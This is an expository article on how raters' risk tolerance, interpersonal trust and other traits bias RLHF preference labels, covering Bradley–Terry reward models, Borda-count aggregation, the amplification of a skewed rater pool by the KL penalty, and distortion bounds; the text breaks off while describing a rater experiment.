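# How raters' risk tolerance, trust and other stable traits affect the preference data used to train language models

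## What preference labels record and how a rater's traits could affect them

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word in a vast number of documents. This alone does not make it a useful assistant, so developers train it further on human judgements of its answers. Usually a person (the rater) reads two answers to the same question and records which is better (the preference label). The developer then trains the model to produce the kind of answers raters preferred. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

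Raters differ in how much risk they will accept and how much they trust strangers. If these traits shift their labels in a consistent direction, a model trained on those labels could be more cautious or more credulous than one trained on other raters' labels, and its developer might never find out why.

### From the rater's screen to the fine-tuned model

Suppose a user with back pain took ibuprofen two hours ago, it hasn't helped, and they ask whether they can also take paracetamol. Answer A is a plain yes for healthy adults. It includes a dose for each drug and a remark that trials, which it doesn't name, have found the combination more effective than either drug alone. Answer B is hedged and contains no dose. It describes the combination as often safe, depending on the user's liver, kidneys and other medicines, and advises them to ask a pharmacist first. Both answers are defensible, and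 the rater picks B.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace what happens to such a label. Before any comparisons come in, the developer has already fine-tuned the model on example answers that people wrote. The labels then go into a reward model, which is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score of an answer. To connect scores with choices, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. For a question $x$, the probability that a rater prefers B to A is

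$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the labels that raters actually gave become as probable as possible under this formula. Only differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every answer changes nothing.

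In the last step the developer tunes the language model, written $\pi$, to produce answers with high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to the version from before this step, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term measures how much the two versions differ, and $\tau$ sets how heavily training penalizes that difference. A single label for answer B has almost no effect, but thousands of labels that favor hedged answers raise the score of hedging in general. The model then hedges more, even on questions that no rater saw. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the labels without a separate reward model, but it uses the same Bradley–Terry formula.

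A preference label records which answer a rater chose, but not why. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was both correct and hedged. The label would be the same whichever of those qualities led to the choice.

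The formula also has no term for the rater. As Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all raters have the same underlying preference, so two raters who disagree about a pair differ only by chance. If 60 of 100 raters choose B, the reward model fits a lead of about 0.4 points for B, whether all 100 were torn and leaned slightly towards B or 60 would always choose B and 40 would always choose A. A common refinement multiplies the score difference by a number $\beta$ for each rater, so that careful raters count as more reliable than careless ones. This helps with carelessness but not with raters who consistently want something else, and failing to model those raters' different preferences can bias the scores.

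### Dispositions, values, groups and passing states

Four things could each lead a rater to choose B, and much of the confusion about raters comes from failing to distinguish them. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, isolates one of them, attitude to risk, with an example. Nate and Kate both value dinner at restaurant A more than twice as much as dinner at restaurant B. Both believe they have a 50% chance of getting a table at A and are certain of one at B. Nate tries A and Kate goes to B. They have the same values and beliefs, and differ only in their attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues mainly treat risk aversion as giving more weight to avoiding the worst outcomes than to gaining the best.

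The same reasoning fits the painkiller question. Let $p$ be the chance that the user is one of the few people whom answer A would harm, $b$ the benefit of A to everyone else, $h$ the size of the harm, and $c$ the value of the safe but less useful answer B. A rater who thinks about consequences will choose A if

$$(1-p)\,b - \lambda\, p\, h > c$$

where $\lambda$ is the extra weight that the rater gives to harm. With invented numbers, say $p = 0.01$, $b = 1$, $h = 50$ and $c = 0.3$, a risk-neutral rater ($\lambda = 1$) gets 0.49 on the left and chooses A. A rater who counts harm double gets −0.01 and chooses B. No real rater does this sum, of course, but it shows where each influence enters.

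Risk tolerance, which underlies $\lambda$, is a willingness to accept a chance of a bad outcome for the sake of a better one that stays fairly stable over time and across situations. Values affect $b$, $h$ and $c$. A rater who believes adults deserve straight answers about their own bodies will put a low value on B without being any less cautious. A passing state, such as tiredness or worry about a sick relative, can raise $\lambda$ temporarily. Demographic group is not in the inequality, but age, sex and nationality may correlate with every quantity that is. If older raters chose B more often, that alone would not show whether they were more cautious, held different values or knew more about kidney disease.

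Interpersonal trust, the general expectation that other people will act honestly and in good faith, works mainly through $p$. It is an unusual disposition because it is at least partly a belief about the world, as Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) note about their own trust measure in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. Their survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries also shows why a question about values is a poor substitute for a measure of disposition. Another worldwide survey asks people how much they resemble someone to whom adventure and risk are important. Across 47 countries, average answers to that question correlated at only 0.32 with average risk taking as Falk and colleagues measured it.

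### Measuring risk tolerance

Economists tend to measure risk tolerance with lotteries, and psychologists with questions. Falk and colleagues used both. In their lottery task, each person chose five times between a coin-toss chance of winning a fixed sum and a smaller sure payment. The interviewer raised the sure payment each time the person chose the lottery and lowered it each time they chose the payment, to narrow down the amount at which they valued the two options equally. Falk and colleagues also asked, "In general, how willing are you to take risks?", and people answered on an 11-point scale. A third approach is to ask how often people do risky things, such as smoking or gambling.

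These methods agree only weakly with one another. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Self-reported willingness to take risks had an average reliability of 0.61, meaning about 61% of the variation between people's answers was not random error. The average was 0.60 for reports of risky behaviour and 0.25 for lotteries and similar tasks. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and between measures of different types it was around 0.1 or lower. For comparison, *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) cites conventional thresholds of 0.5 for agreement between measures of the same thing and 0.8 for a retest after a week or two.

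A lottery for money and a question about one's general character seem to measure partly different things, so noisy tasks are unlikely to be the only reason for the low agreement. Bagaïni and colleagues found that the reliability of the measures explained less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed. There is some evidence that risk measures share a common core. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* describes a general risk factor that researchers extracted from 39 measures, with a six-month retest reliability of 0.85 in a subset of 109 people. Giving raters all 39 measures before a shift would rarely be practical.

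The choice of measure matters a good deal in studies of raters, because random error in a measure multiplies any correlation with it by the square root of the measure's reliability. If risk tolerance really correlated at 0.3 with choosing hedged answers, a study would find a correlation of about 0.23 with a typical self-report question and about 0.15 with a typical lottery task. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, it would need about 140 raters with the self-report question and about 350 with the lottery task. A small study that uses a lottery task and finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that no effect exists.

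Even if they were more reliable, lotteries and self-reports would still measure attitudes to risks to oneself, usually financial ones, whereas a rater of medical answers judges risks to a stranger's health. Questions about specific areas of life come a little closer. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) measured separately how attracted people were to risks in recreation, health, career, finance, safety and social situations. The health question seems best suited to raters of medical answers, though it too concerns the respondent's own health.

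### Measuring interpersonal trust

The standard survey question on trust, used in the United States since 1972, is whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one "can't be too careful" in dealing with them. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) review its faults in *Trust Games and Beyond*. The most serious here is that the question mixes trust with risk tolerance, because its two options are not opposites. The first is a judgement of other people, and the second is a statement about one's own caution. Falk and colleagues avoided this by asking people to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they assume that others have only the best intentions.

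The main alternative is the trust game. One player receives, say, $10 and can send any part of it to an anonymous second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player can return any part of the tripled sum. Sending money is risky because the first player gains only if the second returns more than was sent, so researchers take the amount sent as a measure of trust.

The amount a person sends in a trust game is probably not a pure measure of trust. For *The determinants of trust* (2024), Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues had 7,236 people in six rich countries play the game, and the players sent 6 units out of 10 on average. The same people also divided money with a stranger who could give nothing back, which is a test of generosity. Generosity explained 12.5% of the differences in how much people sent in the trust game, while the amount they expected to get back explained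 6.6%. Fear of betrayal may matter as well. In one experiment that Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe, people demanded better odds before relying on a person than before entering a lottery with identical payoffs. A later experiment found the reverse when the odds were poor, with 54% of players taking the chance on a person and only 29% taking it on a lottery. People seem to treat the risk that a stranger will let them down differently from the risk of a bad draw, and a rater deciding whether to believe a user faces the risk of being let down.

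People's answers to the survey question are only weakly related to how they play the game. Kovacs and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13, and the earlier studies in Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi's review give mixed results on whether the two are related at all. *Trust and cooperative behavior* summarises an experiment with 502 Chicago students that suggests a reason. The students' survey answers reflected what they expected other players to return, while the amount they sent also depended on their willingness to take risks and their concern for others. If so, the survey question suits raters better, because the rater's expectations of the user are what matter in rating, and no money changes hands.

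Survey answers about trust are steadier than decisions in trust games, although by how much is hard to say. Safra, Lettinga and colleagues (2022), in *Variability in repeated economic games*, followed 154 people through ten sessions of trust games over about three weeks. Participants' answers to three trust questions at the start correlated at 0.62 with their answers at the end. For decisions in the game, only 11% of the variation came from consistent differences between people. Safra and colleagues had expected this because they thought decisions in a game depend on the player's mood and surroundings, while a question beginning "Generally speaking" asks for an average over years. But the comparison somewhat understates how consistent people are in the game, since it sets single decisions against an average of three answers. The players also knew that their partners were computer programs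 and what the odds of a fair return were, which makes the task resemble a lottery. A player's average from the first session alone predicted their survey answers about as well as the average from all ten.

Over longer periods, trust is moderately stable, and more stable in adults than in teenagers. According to *Family background and peer victimization are associated with generalized trust* (2026), people's rank order on trust correlated at 0.40 between ages 13 and 15 and at 0.58 between ages 20 and 24.

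### Differences by age, sex and country

Falk and colleagues found that women were less willing than men to take risks in almost all of the 76 countries they studied, and that risk taking also varied with age. Bagaïni and colleagues found that self-reported willingness to take risks is most stable in middle age, and about equally stable in men and women.

How trust varies with age and sex depends on how it is measured. In the 76-country survey, older people were more trusting than younger people, and women were more trusting than men, though Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi note that the sex difference was significant in only a third of the countries. In the trust games of Kovacs and colleagues, women sent 0.6 units less than men, and age made no significant difference.

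The regional averages of Falk and colleagues, in standard deviations from the world mean, are as follows.

| Region | Risk taking | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada, Australia | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Western Europe | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| South and East Asia | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| North Africa and Middle East | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.34 | −0.33 |
| South America | −0.03 | −0.10 |
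| Share of all variation that lies between countries | 9.0% | 8.2% |

Trust differs between sub-Saharan Africa and North America by more than half a standard deviation, which could matter if a developer moved all its rating work from one to the other. In data from 74 countries up to 2009, *A Blessing and a Curse?* also reports far more trust in the Nordic countries than in Latin America or the formerly communist states. But more than nine tenths of the variation in both risk tolerance and trust lies between people in the same country, as the last row of the table shows. In the trust game, ten personal characteristics, including sex and age, together explained only 1.3% of the differences in the amount sent. A developer can therefore infer little about how cautious or trusting a rater is from nationality, age and sex.

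### Possible routes from trait to label

None of the measurements above come from people rating AI answers, so what follows is a set of hypotheses.

The most obvious prediction is that cautious raters favour hedged answers and refusals. In the painkiller example, they would give more weight to the rare user with damaged kidneys and choose B. If this is right, the effect should be large for questions where a direct answer has a small chance of doing serious harm, and should be absent for film recommendations. The effect could also reverse. A cautious rater might think that a person in pain at two in the morning will not find a pharmacist and may guess a dose if the model doesn't give one, and so judge B the riskier answer. Raters might also be cautious about their own jobs. Someone who fears losing the work may choose whichever answer seems closest to the employer's guidelines. This would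 produce more labels for B under some guidelines and more for A under others, even if the rater weighs harm to users the same way.

Trust could affect how a rater judges two parts of the example: the user's account and the unsupported remark about trials. A trusting rater assumes that the user really has back pain, has taken only what they mention and wants the doses for the stated reason. A distrustful rater may wonder whether the user has left something out or is planning an overdose, and will see more danger in A. A distrustful rater may also mark down the remark about trials, which a trusting rater may let pass.

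The second of these is less certain, because the remark comes from a machine. Trust in AI, the expectation that an AI system is competent and reliable, may have little to do with trust in people. Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated*, found a correlation close to zero between the two, though their sample of 90 young men in China was small enough to miss a weak one. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (2026), which also used a Chinese sample, found that a general propensity to trust played a part in trust in other people and in AI with a physical body, but had no significant role in trust in AI without one, such as chatbots. A survey question about trust in "most people" may therefore predict how a rater treats the user but not whether the same rater believes the model.

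In the painkiller example, caution and distrust both favour B, so we can't tell from a label for B which trait influenced the rater. But the two traits are only weakly related in people. In the data of Kovacs and colleagues, risk tolerance explained just 1.3% of the differences in how much people sent in a trust game. A study that measured both traits in the same raters could therefore separate their effects, especially if it included pairs where caution and distrust favour different replies, such as a heavily hedged reply that relies on an unnamed trial and a direct one that cites its source.

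## What happens mathematically when rater traits are left out of the model

Suppose cautious raters favour hedged answers. The reward model's input contains only a question and an answer, so it must give each answer the same score whether or not the rater was cautious. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes a rater's identity and their private reading of the instructions. The paper's main theorem describes how training combines the labels of raters who disagree.

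### Training as a vote among raters

Let $p(a,b)$ be the probability that a rater drawn at random from the pool prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$. If a question has $m$ possible answers, the Borda count of $a$ is its average chance of beating one of the others:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by Borda count, so $r(a) > r(b)$ exactly when $BC(a) > BC(b)$. Borda count is an old voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it.

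The proof is short. At the scores that make the observed labels most probable, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to each score is zero, which gives, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The right side is the number of actual wins for $a$, which equals $m-1$ times its Borda count. The left side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for $a$. Adding ½ to the left side, for an imaginary contest between $a$ and itself, makes it a sum over all $m$ answers. This sum depends on $a$ only through $r(a)$ and rises as $r(a)$ rises, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score.

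The theorem assumes that labels are unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Real reward models are neural networks that generalise from a few answers to many others, so they will follow the rule only roughly. In a small simulation where Siththaranjan and colleagues could calculate everything exactly, the learned scores stayed close to the Borda count and differed from average utility, the mean value raters place on an answer.

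### When the winner is not the answer raters value most

Take the painkiller question again. Suppose 60% of raters value the hedged answer 1 unit more than the direct one, 40% value the direct answer 3 units more, and each rater always picks their favourite. The hedged answer gets 60% of the labels. With only two answers that is also its Borda count, so it gets the higher score. But its average advantage in utility is

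$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$$

The direct answer is better by 0.6 units on average, but the reward model still ranks it second because the labels didn't record how strongly each rater preferred their chosen answer.

This result depends on raters being perfectly consistent. Suppose each rater chooses with the randomness that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, with one unit of utility equal to one point of score. A rater in the 60% group then picks the hedged answer 73% of the time, while a rater in the 40% group picks it only 5% of the time. Overall, the hedged answer gets 46% of the labels and loses. Random choices carry some information about intensity because people with weak preferences waver more. The more optimistic results in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) rely on this fact. But the fitted lead of the direct answer is only 0.17 points, while its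 true average lead is 0.6, because the probability of choosing an answer levels off near 100% as the preference for it gets stronger.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of ranks. An answer's Borda count is the share of answers that a rater likes less, averaged over all raters. A rater who finds an answer vital therefore adds no more to its score than a rater who finds it only slightly better than the rest. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions and 80% of its users come from richer families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. This slightly helps the majority and badly harms the students who need the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving full weight to intense preferences is also dangerous, because the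 people with the most extreme preferences may want something harmful.

Borda count can favor an answer with a lower average value even when every majority prefers the answer with the higher one. In another example from the same paper, 60% of raters value answer $a$ at 10 and the rest at 0. Answer $b$ is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the rest, and answer $c$ is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. Answer $a$ beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, and $b$ beats $c$ by 90% to 10%. But the reward model ranks $b$ first, because its large win over $c$ raises its average win rate to 65%, above the 60% for $a$.

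Few people love an answer like $b$, but few object to it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with summaries. A third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but training favours medium ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason why chatbots' answers feel like a "safe average". If so, a model that hedges too much isn't good evidence that its raters were cautious, because a mixed pool of raters could produce the same behaviour.

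The ranking by Borda count matches the ranking by average utility if each rater's deviation from the average is random noise that is independent from one answer to the next and has the same distribution for every answer. Carelessness might come close to meeting this condition, but a stable trait such as caution would not, because a cautious rater deviates in the same direction on every hedged answer.

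Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context on real reward models. They used a dataset in which some labels recorded which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. GPT-3.5 relabelled a random half by the opposite criterion, so that the criterion could not be inferred from the question. They then tested the reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both. A pool of bold and cautious raters might produce a similar compromise, but the experiment varied the labelling criterion, not raters' risk tolerance.

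### Which traits cancel in a comparison

Some differences between raters have no effect on preference labels at all. Suppose that rater $i$ values answer $y$ to question $x$ at

$$v_i(x,y) = q(x,y) + c_i + t_i\,h(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the quality that all raters agree on, $c_i$ is the rater's general leniency, $h$ is how hedged the answer is, and $t_i$ is how much the rater likes hedging. When the rater compares answers B and A, what matters is the difference:

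$$v_i(x,B) - v_i(x,A) = q(x,B) - q(x,A) + t_i\,\big[h(x,B) - h(x,A)\big]$$

Leniency cancels out when a rater compares two answers. A generous rater who would score them 5 and 4 out of 5 and a harsh one who would score them 3 and 2 produce the same label. A rater's liking for hedging can still affect the label, but only when one answer hedges more than the other. A trait can therefore bias preference labels only if it interacts with some feature on which the two answers differ.

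This limits how trust could affect the labels. If a distrustful rater suspects that the user is lying about their back pain, and so thinks less of any answer to that user, the suspicion lowers the rater's opinion of both answers equally and cancels out when the two are compared. It affects the label only if the rater thinks a dishonest user could do more harm with one answer than with the other, for example because one contains doses.

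When raters instead score single answers, say for safety on a scale from 1 to 5, leniency does not cancel out. This limits what studies of such ratings can prove about preference data. If cautious raters score every answer half a point lower, a rating study will show a clear effect of risk tolerance, while preference labels from the same people would show none. The reverse can also happen. Suppose cautious raters score hedged answers half a point higher and direct answers half a point lower. A study with equal numbers of hedged and direct answers will then show no difference in average ratings, even though the preference labels would differ a lot. To support conclusions about preference labels, a rating study has to test whether the trait's effect depends on the type of answer, or compare the scores the same rater gave to two answers to one question.

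The protection also depends on how a developer collects the labels. If one rater scores answer A, another scores answer B, and the developer records the higher score as the winner, any difference in the raters' leniency directly affects the label.

### A pool with too many cautious raters

A preference for hedged answers does not cancel out, so the mix of raters matters. Suppose the pool consists of cautious raters, who value the hedged answer one logit more than the direct answer on the Bradley–Terry scale, and tolerant raters, who value it one logit less. A cautious rater then chooses the hedged answer with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, and a tolerant rater chooses it with probability $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$.

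If half of the pool is cautious, the hedged answer gets exactly 50% of the labels. If 75% is cautious, it gets

$$0.75 \times 0.731 + 0.25 \times 0.269 = 0.616$$

With two answers, the condition for the best scores says simply that the predicted share must equal the actual share, $\sigma(\text{gap}) = 0.616$. Solving for the gap gives

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{0.616}{0.384} \approx 0.47$$

In the half-and-half pool, the gap is $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$. The pool's true average preference is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ points, so the fitted score is nearly accurate for the pool. The pool itself is the problem if the people who will use the model are half cautious and half tolerant, with a true average of zero.

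Half a point may sound small, but the next stage of training magnifies it. Written out for a single question, the training objective from the previous section is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \tau \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$. These probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

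$$r(y) - \tau \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \tau - \lambda = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for the hedged answer B by the formula for the direct answer A removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} \times e^{(r(B)-r(A))/\tau}$$

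With a penalty of $\tau = 0.1$, the 75% pool multiplies the odds of the hedged answer by $e^{0.47/0.1}$, or about 110. A model that gave the two answers equally often before this stage would then give the hedged one 99% of the time, and a model that had hedged 10% of the time would do so 92% of the time. The same calculation for other pools, starting from equal odds, gives the following results.

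| Cautious share of pool | Labels for hedged answer | Score gap | Odds multiplied by | Model hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 55% | 52.3% | 0.09 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 60% | 54.6% | 0.19 | 6.4 | 86% |
| 75% | 61.6% | 0.47 | 110 | 99% |
| 100% | 73.1% | 1.00 | 22,000 | over 99.9% |

When 55% of the raters are cautious, the resulting model hedges almost three-quarters of the time, even though the labels split only 52.3% to 47.7%. The pool is so close to even that few developers would notice the imbalance.

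The amplification depends on the size of the penalty. With $\tau = 1$, the odds in the 75% case would rise only by a factor of 1.6, and the model would hedge 61.6% of the time, the same as the share of labels that favour hedging. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied models that reproduce the pool's choices in this way in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They proved that if raters always pick their favourite and each contributes the same share of the labels on every question, the average effect on people's welfare is the same as choosing one rater at random and doing what that rater wants. With a smaller penalty, the result is closer to winner-takes-all.

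The formula gives the end point of training, but developers may stop well before then. A real model also chooses among a vast number of possible answers, many of them partly hedged. Nobody measured the one-point preferences that produce the factor of 110, so it is best read as a sign of how sensitive the outcome can be.

### Why more labels from the same pool do not help

When rater traits are left out of the model, collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that Bradley–Terry training minimises a constant plus a measure of the distance between the pool's preference probabilities and those the scores predict. With enough labels, the scores converge to the best available match for the pool's preferences. If the pool is 75% cautious, that match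 is a score gap of 0.47.

With 1,000 independent labels from that pool, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.34 to 0.60. With 100,000 labels it runs from 0.46 to 0.48. If the users are evenly split, the correct gap for them is 0, so the extra labels make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate.

More raters can help if the developer draws them at random from the users. Suppose half of users are cautious and the developer recruits 40 raters. There is about a 13% chance that at least 60% of them will be cautious, which is enough to multiply the odds of hedging by six or more. Collecting a million labels from those 40 people instead of a thousand would not change this risk. If the developer recruits in a way that attracts cautious people, adding raters doesn't help either, and the developer has to correct the makeup of the pool.

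The choice of pairs can also change the outcome, even with unlimited labels. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is better, and both rank a third answer between those two. When the third answer's share of the answers raters see rises from 2% to 4%, the trained model's favourite switches from one of the two main answers to the other, although no one's preferences have changed. Shirali and colleagues then checked 1,519 questions from the Pew Research Center's US opinion surveys, using preferences they estimated for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. For 20% of the questions, showing some options more often than others could change the Borda ranking, and for 9% it could change the winner. In studies of raters, two pools with identical dispositions could therefore produce different models because they saw different pairs.

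### What labels reveal without rater identities

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a developer who wants to learn average utility cannot detect the problem from the labels alone. Suppose every rater values answer $a$ at 0. In one world, half of the raters value answer $b$ at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. If raters always pick their favourite, $b$ gets half of the labels in both worlds, so no method can determine from any number of labels whether $b$ is better or worse than $a$ on average. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any population with at least two types of rater whose choices vary smoothly with their preferences, which includes Bradley–Terry raters.

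Like the 60–40 split in the previous section, an even split could come from raters who are all torn or from two groups who always disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that it could also come from raters who have no preference but have to pick an answer. A developer would want to average the random choices of torn raters, but might give different users different answers if the split is lasting, or ask a better question if raters have no preference. Anonymous forced choices show only the overall share for each answer, which is the same in all three situations.

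Asking the same rater twice helps. If disagreement is just noise, raters will contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another. If it reflects lasting differences, they will contradict themselves less. Saravanan and colleagues proved that

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{V}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two raters disagree about a pair and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one rater gives different answers on two occasions. To define $V$, count a choice of the hedged answer as +1 and a choice of the direct one as −1. Each rater then has an average choice over many repetitions, and $V$ is the variance of these averages between raters. In the half-and-half pool above, two raters disagree 50% of the time and a single rater changes their mind 39% of the time, so the gap is 11 percentage points. In a pool where everyone was torn, both figures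 would be 50%.

The formula assumes that the two answers from one rater are independent apart from the rater's lasting preference. A rater who remembers their first answer and repeats it would make noise look like a stable trait. Repeated questions also can't detect hidden ties, which the developer can find only by letting raters say they have no preference.

Repeated labels show that raters differ, but not why. Nor do they show whether the pool resembles the users.

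A developer who knows each rater's type can do better. Shirali and colleagues proved that if every type of rater labels every pair, training can recover average utility. But with more than three types, methods that skip the reward model, such as direct preference optimization, can do this only by discarding every pair on which the types disagree. In their test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively, a reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with average utility on 89.6% of test pairs. One trained on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9%. The gap of 4.3 percentage points is far smaller than the most alarming examples suggest.

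### How far training can fall short of average utility

Gölz and colleagues calculated how large the loss can be. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the utility difference multiplied by $\beta$, so the largest possible preference is $\beta$ points. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility of the trained model. A distortion of 2 means that the trained model may achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

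Some distortion is unavoidable. If each person provides one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is 1.08 for $\beta = 1$, 2.5 for $\beta = 5$ and 5.0 for $\beta = 10$. The proof builds a population whose labels contain no useful information. With $\beta = 5$, for example, about 2.5% of people might value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The labels then split evenly between any two answers, although the special answer's average utility is 2.5 times that of any other.

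Standard RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. Gölz and colleagues showed only that it grows no faster than $\beta^2$. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, have since lowered this upper bound to twice the unavoidable minimum, or about 5.1 for $\beta = 5$. The loss is small when preferences are weak. With $\beta = 1$, which matches the one-point preferences of the cautious and tolerant raters above, Gölz and colleagues' upper bound is 1.17.

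When the model may move only a limited distance from its starting point, the worst-case loss for RLHF grows exponentially with $\beta$. This happens because the answers that raters compare can differ from the answers that the model can give. Suppose most comparisons include a popular answer $c$ that the original model almost never produces. Training fits the scores mainly to those comparisons and may get the order of two other answers, $a$ and $b$, badly wrong. But the limit keeps the model from switching to $c$, so it has to produce $a$ or $b$. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when raters compare answers in the same proportions as the original model produces them.

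A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the unavoidable minimum with or without the limit. Instead of scoring each answer, it trains the model to win at least half of its direct comparisons with any other model that the limit allows. The guarantee covers the average over the whole population, but *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it does not extend to groups of users. A model could come close to the best average while serving risk-tolerant people badly.

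These guarantees also assume that the raters are a random sample of the users. If 75% of the raters were cautious, Nash learning would favour the hedged answer just as RLHF does. If users were evenly split between cautious and tolerant, average utility would be the same for either answer, so it would not show that the hedged answer fails to suit the tolerant half. If 60% of users were tolerant, always giving the hedged answer would satisfy 40% of users, whereas the direct answer would satisfy 60%. This distortion of 1.5 would come entirely from the choice of raters.

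## Experiments that measured raters' risk attitudes, trust or personality

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) mainly examines whether tests designed for people also work on language models. In September 2026, its 254 participants in the United States and Britain took two tests of risk tolerance and compared models' advice on risky decisions. Because the study recorded both each rater's risk tolerance and their choices between two answers to the same question, it provides the most direct evidence so far on whether cautious people prefer cautious answers.

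### Risk tolerance and the choice between two answers

Each participant filled in DOSPERT, a 30-question survey about how likely they would be to do things such as take a skydiving class, have an affair or move to a city far from their family. They also chose between sure payments and lotteries with a $10 prize, and one in ten received a bonus that depended on these choices. In a separate part of the study, which came either first or last, they described two dilemmas from their own lives, such as whether to retrain for a new career. For each, they read one answer from Grok 4.20, which tends to give bolder advice, and one from GPT 5.6 Terra, which tends to be more cautious. The answers were unlabelled and in random order. Participants rated which answer they preferred and which they would want to hear, and Fish and colleagues averaged the ratings into a score from −2 (strongly for GPT) to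 +2 (strongly for Grok).

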